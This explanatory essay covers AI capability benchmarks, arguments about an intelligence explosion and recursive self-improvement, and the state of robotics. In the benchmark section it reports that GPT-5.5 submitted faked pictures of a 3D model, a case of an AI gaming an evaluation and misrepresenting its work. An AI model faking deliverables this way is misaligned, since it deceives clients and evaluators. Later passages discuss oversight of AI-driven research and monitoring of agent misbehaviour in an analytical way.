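Most jobs involve more than answering questions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Nearly all came from professionals who had already done the work and supplied the brief, the input files and their finished version. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people judged each AI attempt, which passed if at least two thought that a reasonable client would accept it and that it met the brief at least as well as the professional's version.

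In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the gain came from a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

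A score of 41.3 percent means that the model matched or beat a specialist on about two projects in five and fell short on the rest. The 2025 results were uneven. AI agents could already match professionals at separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. But they also drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, showed a house whose features changed from one view to the next, and delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when that required viewing or operating it.

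Each project in the index compares the AI with someone who does that kind of work for a living, but hardly any freelancer could do all the other projects. A good architect would probably fail at most of the audio and game projects. Fable 5.2 may therefore already do better across the whole index than any one person could, while still losing to the specialists as a group.

Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes physical work, work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. Every brief was complete before the agent began, so nobody had to find out what the client wanted. These omissions probably make AI look more capable than it is. On the other hand, the index also excludes back-end software development, and coding is one of the things AI does best.

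Judging the work is also difficult. AI judges tried by the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold, according to 新智元. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. A computer can check a Lean proof reliably and cheaply, but it cannot yet do the same for an architect's drawings. This probably helps explain why AI has advanced so much further in mathematics, since developers can train a system on millions of attempts if a program can mark them.

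Researchers at Epoch AI ran a similar test on their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues reported that in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 percent of the available marks, though a report with that score may still have to be redone. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

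### Can intelligence be ranked on one scale?

Some critics think the comparison is a mistake. Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but few people would call it smarter than a person. In an essay the same year, François Chollet argued that all intelligence, including that of the human brain, is specialized for particular problems and surroundings.

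The 2026 scores partly support them, because the models' ranking changes from test to test. The last row below shows ratings from head-to-head comparisons, and the other rows show percentages.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TheoPhysEval, with web access | 98 | 92 | not tested |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | 67.7 | 74.2 |
| FrontierSWE (software) | 65.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
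| Remote Labor Index | 20.8 | 21.3 | 41.3 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 1569 | 1800 | 1785 |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, but the ranking of models still depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

Still, people can compare two minds without a single scale. If a machine did every mental task better than every person, it would be superhuman however the tasks were weighted. Kelly's objection matters when people and AI are each better at some tasks, as they were in 2026. Chollet himself later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills given what it already knows, though he tied this measure to a stated range of tasks.

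David Chalmers's reply, in a 2010 paper, works even if intelligence is not one quantity or does not exist as a separate thing. He supposes that there is some capacity, G, perhaps skill at designing AI, such that a system with more G can build systems whose G is higher again by at least the same proportion. He also supposes that another capacity people care about, H, such as skill at science, tends to rise with G. If nothing gets in the way, G grows at an increasing pace and H grows with it. This answers the claim that an intelligence explosion makes no sense, but whether any capacity builds on itself in this way, and how closely other abilities follow, are still factual questions. The first depends on how far AI can speed up AI research.

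The evidence is mixed on how closely AI abilities improve together. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2, or its sister model Mythos 5.2, with the previous version on fourteen tests, from protein design to simulated robotics, and the newer model did better on all of them. Chalmers would hope to see this result, although Anthropic chose the tests. But the same model can also be much better at one kind of task than another. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of the physics problems but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Williams raises the possibility of AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

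The objection is stronger against Kurzweil's account, in which machines pass human level almost immediately after reaching it because they can copy skills from one another. A machine can copy a skill only after another machine has it. AI outperformed the best mathematicians on some problems while it still did worse than freelancers on most of their projects, so "human level" has turned out to be many thresholds, which AI is crossing years apart.

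## AI that improves AI

AI can speed up AI research long before it matches people at everything, because it only has to be good at writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If better AI then does more of that work, or does it better, each improvement can speed up the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and it is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion.

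### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turned I. J. Good's sketch of an intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
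4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers makes a much weaker claim about timing than most people who predict a singularity.

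Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. To get from there to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, they need a method that produces more intelligent systems as they improve it. Chalmers notes that better sex does not produce more intelligent children, and that copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, and AI developers have taken that route.

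The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If that machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on, the 49th machine will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the series. This assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He also describes how it could fail. If the gain halves at each step, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the people who started the series.

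The thesis needs to hold only for some type of AI system and for enough steps to reach superintelligence. Chalmers had little evidence for it. He mainly cited Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let him design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment, the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, but they do not show that the thesis is false. Whether it holds is an open question about how research works.

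### When progress speeds itself up

A simple growth model makes that question more precise. Let A be the level of AI technology, E the research effort that goes into improving it, and k a constant that sets the overall speed:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

The growth rate is the percentage increase per year. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the problem gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. Nick Bostrom used a looser version of this model in 2014, dividing the design effort applied to AI by its "recalcitrance", the effort required for each unit of improvement.

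As long as people supply all the effort, A has no direct effect on E. A fixed number of researchers would then make slower and slower progress, and steady growth would require more of them every year. If AI supplies the effort instead, in proportion to A, replacing E with A gives a growth rate of k × A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

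| Effort exponent λ | Length of each doubling | Years to ten doublings | What happens later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 5.8 | A becomes infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1.0 | same as the last | 10 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times the last | 30 | Growth keeps slowing |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. A modest difference in λ changes how long they take from under six years to thirty. The difference is not obvious at first, because the second doubling takes about ten months in the fast case and fifteen in the slow one. Growth in the fast case is hyperbolic, so something outside the formula would have to stop it.

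### The threshold for a self-sustaining loop

The model assumes that every improvement goes straight back into research. In practice, someone has to test it, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds these steps and derives a threshold that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is the gain in later research productivity that a small improvement in AI's research ability would bring if there were no obstacles. The fraction of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment is χ, which lies between 0 and 1, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. When R is below 1, the effect dies away.

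Suppose that a is 3 and σ is 2. R is then 0.75 if half the gain survives and 1.2 if 80 percent survives. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold without changing its AI, by getting better at testing and adopting the ideas the AI already produces. If the exponents are constant and improvements feed back without delay, Burtsev's model reduces to the growth equation above, and R is λ divided by β.

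However much research a laboratory does, an improvement cannot compound until the next system is in use, so the delay between systems limits how fast the loop can run. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, an extra bit of capability takes at least about 1.9 years to double.

The loop can also stall. In Burtsev's main scenarios, research gets harder without limit as AI approaches the best that current methods allow, so R eventually falls below 1 and stays there until someone finds a new approach. He calculates how long it would take, starting from 2026, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, and then superintelligence. The case without feedback matches recent expert surveys on AGI.

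| Feedback strength a | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

AI research by AI can matter a great deal without an explosion. When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, but feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. When a is 3, R peaks only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI, but the head start still shortens the later wait by 60 years. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts, because nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ.

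Burtsev's threshold can also apply to a whole industry. Three laboratories might each have an R of 0.7 on their own. If each also gains 0.2 from each of the other two, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, R for the group is 1.1. No laboratory could tell from its own records that the group had passed the threshold.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude graders then rated AI's role from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).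 AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

Claude rated its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. The estimate also doesn't show how much faster the research went. Because the scale has only six levels, a moderate improvement could have moved many tasks into "led by AI" at about the same time. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent probably reflects a real change, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

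Figures on code need to be read with even more care. Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic said the share was over 90 percent in September and that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Its models clearly did not start improving 45 times as fast. More code speeds up research only if writing code was what held it back.

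Choosing what to do next is more central to research. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that AI made engineering at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gap arises because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input alongside computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. These figures are one person's informed guess, but AI has surely sped up engineering more than overall progress.

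The size of that last share matters because better algorithms are the part of progress that AI could produce without waiting for new chip factories. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. These findings make a loop that runs mainly through software more plausible, but they do not show whether people or AI found the better algorithms.

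### Fast progress without a loop

AI progress seems to have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February as it did from 2022 through 2025. Their colleagues Kinniment, Shetty et al. (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research needs are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

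The timing fits a self-sustaining loop, since AI's part in the research grew over the same months, but progress has sped up before without one. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of many benchmarks rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. AI could not have led much of that research, since Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's work in February 2026. People found a productive new method and spent heavily on it, which may also explain the more recent speedup.

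In the growth model, speed alone doesn't show whether the loop is self-sustaining. Raising k tenfold, by hiring more people or buying more chips, makes the first doubling ten times as fast, but if λ is 0.7, each doubling still takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If λ is 1.05, the loop is self-sustaining, but each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, a difference too small to detect in a few years of uneven data.

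Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the feedback exponent from records that companies already keep, by tracking how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises. This is easy to calculate, but budgets and staff have also been growing, and a careless analyst would credit AI with their effects. Burtsev recommends checking whether each increase in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. A company could do this properly only by comparing research done with stronger and weaker AI while holding staff and computing power fixed, and no published figures come from such a comparison.

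### Do harder problems stop the loop?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the slow fish near the surface first, and every later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

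His best example comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept Moore's law going only by putting far more people and money into research.

This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the growth model already allows for that through β and can still produce runaway growth. The semiconductor figures even give some support to that possibility. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the effort needed to maintain that pace rose only eighteen-fold. In the model, that makes λ about five times β. If chips could have designed chips, and twice the transistors had meant twice the useful research, the industry would have been far above the threshold.

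The argument depends heavily on that "if", and Thorstad disputes the assumption behind it. He cites findings by Thompson and colleagues that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He points out that if intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

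This result depends partly on the units. Every 400-point increase in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers admits that his argument can succeed with one measure of intelligence and fail with its logarithm. For the loop, the relevant measure is research output, which AI can increase without getting any cleverer. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. These researchers will sometimes duplicate one another's work, so λ may well be below 1. The key question is whether λ is below β, and nobody yet knows.

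Thorstad's case is strongest against the version of the singularity he sets out to refute, in which AI keeps accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his targets is Bostrom's 2014 model, in which the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9, and the curve heads for infinity at month 18. That claim needs much better evidence than anyone has produced. Thorstad's objections are much weaker against a burst of progress that runs for several doublings and then slows, and he sets aside weaker economic claims.

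### Computing power and the time experiments take

A single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be only ten times as fast. Similarly, if Claude did its 26 percent of Anthropic's work instantly and the other work took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This calculation treats the share of tasks as a share of time and ignores the help that AI gives with the rest.

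Computing power is the most likely bottleneck because researchers test most ideas by training models. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes full recursive self-improvement as a state in which only computing power limits the pace.

In Burtsev's example, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI, and capacity grows by about 28 percent a year. If the world reached AGI with twice the capacity AGI needed, the wait for superintelligence in his scenario with a = 3 would lengthen from about 12 years to about 16. But raw AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, a pace at which a hundredfold increase takes about five years. So a shortage of chips would matter most if hardware growth slowed sharply or the software loop were very fast.

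Some researchers expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI finds better algorithms fast enough to accelerate progress without additional chips. However, many new algorithms help little in small experiments but a lot in large training runs. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms may therefore depend on growth in computing power, and would stop if that growth stopped. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for the size of training runs to change much. His conclusion seems to depend heavily on this guess, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

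Experiments take time as well as chips. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who tests the best available idea with probability b and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, the chance of success on each test is b + (1 − b)r. When one idea in ten works, a researcher with perfect judgment (b = 1) succeeds every time and one with b = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so perfect judgment makes the search about five times as fast. Even if almost no ideas worked, the speedup over b = 0.1 could not exceed ten times. In Luuk's simulations, the researcher with perfect judgment needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, and 9.4 when they were fast and digital.

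The exact ceiling depends on how Luuk defines intelligence, so it matters less than the reasoning behind it. His researcher can choose better tests but cannot invent shorter ones, though good scientists often do. He also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. A small experiment may finish within hours, but full training runs take much longer and probably set the length of the cycle.

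### Who checks the results

A laboratory could try to fully automate AI improvement by letting a model write the training data for its successor. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why this is not enough. A successor that learns to copy its predecessor's output perfectly is no better than its predecessor. In practice, it sees only a sample of that output, and anything rare that the sample misses can be lost permanently. If models from the same family also judge the results, rising scores may reflect only growing agreement among those models.

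Improvement therefore needs a test that can prove the model wrong. Modern AI makes it very easy to propose ideas, so Zenil and colleagues expect checking them to become the bottleneck. In Burtsev's terms, a large number of unchecked ideas lowers χ.

AI research has a good answer to some of this, because many of its tests come from outside the model. Code runs or crashes, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a new model predicts unseen text better or worse than the old one. Zenil and colleagues agree that an AI could learn from such tests without people. They also say the developers of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra models have begun to combine language models with methods that build and test explicit programs.

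The checks are weakest where success is a matter of judgment, such as whether a research direction is promising or whether a new model is safe. People still make the final decisions there, but they can review little of the work unless they slow the loop down. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for possible misbehaviour and passes only about 50 to human reviewers.

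Companies might also deliberately slow AI's improvement of AI, which Chalmers would count as a defeater. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory set limits based partly on how well its models predict text, and cross a limit only when it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan replied that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw drawbacks in basing limits on text prediction. Text prediction is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its AI became a much better researcher.

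## Robots and physical work

The loop that speeds up AI research produces software, which cannot lay a brick, wash a patient or pick a strawberry by itself. To change all of society, AI needs either robots or a great many people to carry out its instructions. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom.

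Scientific research also depends on physical work, because slow physical tests delay even a researcher with perfect judgment, as in Luuk's simulations. Laboratory robots can measure out liquids and move samples all night, but there are not many of them. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reports in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) that about 16,700 medical robots were sold in 2024, up 91 percent. The increase includes robots for surgery and rehabilitation as well as laboratory work, according to EMSNow's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*.

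Automation also does not speed up the slowest part of many experiments. If cells need nine days to grow and a technician needs one day to prepare and measure them, a robot that works instantly cuts the total from ten days to nine. The robot could run hundreds of these experiments at once, which helps a researcher with many separate ideas to test, but helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

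### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this paradox to evolution. Natural selection has worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

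The paradox still held in late 2026. Thirteen days after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026), a story in Popular Science, called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks robots have yet taken on. In his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that cloth is awkward because a towel can bunch up in countless ways, while a wooden block can rest on only six sides.

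*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. This works in a factory when each car door arrives in exactly the same place.

### How robots learn

Developers now train vision-language-action models for robots in less orderly places. These models take in camera images, an instruction in words, such as "put the cup on the coaster", and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and they output movement commands. *A1* (2026) presents an open-source model of this kind that produces commands for the next eight time steps from each camera frame. Developers usually start with a model that already connects pictures with text, and so can recognize a cup, then train it further on robot data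 to teach it how to pick one up.

Most of this data comes from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms, and repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of two-armed robot, equal to ten years of full-time work for one person. It then tested the model on 100 tasks, with another 130 recordings for each. Identical robots can copy skills from one another in seconds, as Kurzweil expected, but a new task or a different body often still requires new recordings. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports promising early results on tasks its model was not specifically trained for, after training on more than 5,000 hours of robot data.

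Robots can practise more cheaply in simulation than in the real world. In a virtual kitchen, for example, software can change the objects and lighting at random so that the model does not come to rely on one scene. But results in simulation can overstate how well a model will work on a real robot. The A1 model succeeded 96.6 percent of the time on a standard simulated test and 56.7 percent of the time on real robots, although the tasks were different.

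Video of people doing chores is even cheaper and far more plentiful. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that adding such video roughly doubled performance in situations that only the human footage covered, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

Robots also need to learn from their mistakes. *Failing Forward* (2026) explains that models trained only on successful attempts often cannot recover when something goes wrong, because the recordings contain no examples of recovery. Physical Intelligence lets its robot work until it makes a mistake, then has an operator take over and demonstrate the recovery, and trains the model on that demonstration. The company also uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot evaluates its own actions by how the whole attempt turned out.

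### Robots at work in 2026

Older types of robots do most of the world's robotic work. The table combines counts from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, IFR's service-robot report and Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

| Robots in 2025 | Number | Change in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | +9% |
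| Industrial robots installed | over 600,000 | +11% |
| Professional service robots shipped | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| Humanoids sold for industrial and professional use | about 7,000 | first count |

China installed 59 percent of new industrial robots, and its government has put robotics at the centre of its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics. The federation expects worldwide installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is about 7 percent a year, which is healthy for a mature industry but far slower than growth in AI.

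Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a very small base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. This figure is higher than the federation's at least partly because the federation leaves out consumer and military models. Neither figure is a good measure of how much useful work humanoids do. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that research institutions and companies collecting training data bought many of them, and that carmakers were trying them in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers". Bank of America expects 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Investors have had reason for caution. *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Boston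 Dynamics had shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators had slowed a rush of humanoid companies to the stock market.

The best figures for work without a human operator come from the companies themselves. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Physical Intelligence said in February 2026 that a robot running its model at a commercial cleaner's had operated autonomously 92 percent of the time, and that another had packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse with little human help. At 92 percent, a person has to control the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. One operator could look after twelve robots at most, and only if no two needed help at the same time. A customer's account on Physical Intelligence's website says that a "remote intervention team" gets less tired with each new model.

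Researchers usually publish success rates per attempt, not hours between failures, but the second can be calculated from the first and the robot's speed. A robot that packs 165 items an hour and gets 99 percent of them right fails about every 36 minutes. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, it has to get 99.92 percent right. Current models are far below that on varied tasks. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.8 percent on four tasks with real robots, against 65 percent for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. A1 also beat π0.5, by 56.7 percent to 47.5 percent, on a different and apparently harder set of tasks.

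Longer and less familiar jobs are even harder for robots. In a simulated test of household tasks, the World Dreamer model completed 80.8 percent of simple tasks it had trained on, 60 percent of familiar tasks with several steps, and 30.6 percent of new combinations. Errors add up over many steps. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes ten in a row only about 60 percent of the time, unless it can detect and fix its mistakes.

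Some failures have simple remedies. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a Physical Intelligence researcher describes an air-fryer task on which the success rate rose from 5 to 95 percent after half an hour of rewording the instructions. This is encouraging, but it is also a reason to distrust any single success rate, high or low. Better general models may also help. Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that the company is putting its Gemini model into humanoids and other robot bodies.

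### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the companies training humanoids on video are collecting the wrong data. He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what matters to people. For example, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and speech recognition built on their work. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

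Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because most learn what to do next from what their sensors detect now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

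The match experiment is weaker evidence for the importance of touch than it looks, because the woman did light the match. A robot that took 28 seconds to do a seven-second job might still be worth having if it were cheap and worked all night. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and many robots cannot. Binder gives a better counterexample in people who farm and weld with split-hook artificial hands, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. If a good enough mind can do that much with a hook, a lot of manual work depends more on control than on feeling in the fingertips.

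Holson proposed a "robot Olympics" of fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, and Brooks used it to show how far robots had to go. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved several of these tasks by giving its latest model extra training on them. This was a company demonstration, and eWeek called the robot's performance still brittle, with success depending on things like the lighting or a slightly wet sponge. The robot failed the shirt-sleeve task because its gripper was too wide, a problem that more training data would not fix.

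These results count against Brooks's view that training without touch will achieve little. They do not show general dexterity, because the company trained for each chore. Brooks had already complained that robot hands do well in videos of one task and badly beyond it, and World Dreamer's 30.6 percent on new combinations suggests that this criticism still holds. Folding laundry also suits today's robots. Holson notes that it needs little force, only a simple pinch, and a precision of one to three centimetres. Threading a needle or fitting a tight connector needs much more precision. Both sides have money at stake, since Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

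### Robots that build robots

A few thousand robots would change little, even if they were excellent. The most dramatic forecasts therefore assume that robots will build more robots, the physical counterpart of AI improving AI.

Binder starts from the fact that workers can't be manufactured, so extra factories are little use today without people to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots did all the work, the economy could put nearly everything it made into further growth. Using 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people kept half the output for themselves, it would double every 20 months. Davidson and MacAskill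 discuss a case for doubling every week.

All this assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Binder argues that such an AI could also run robots, because remote jobs already include real-time control and spatial reasoning, and because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This is the weakest step in his argument, because mathematics is also remote work, and AI's success at it has not made robots reliable. He calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when anyone could build one.

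Suppose 16,000 humanoid robots, about as many as manufacturers made in 2025, could do all the work of making more. If their number doubled every year, there would be 16,000 × 2^t of them after t years, ignoring wear.

Slow production of a single part could limit how many robots are built. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes about 3 million reducers of one important type each year. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, with none left for other uses.

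| Years | No shortage | Reducer supply doubles every two years | Reducer supply stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 512,000 | 512,000 | 512,000 |
| 10 | 16 million | 16 million | 3 million |
| 15 | 524 million | 196 million | 5.5 million |
| 20 | 17 billion | 1.2 billion | 8 million |

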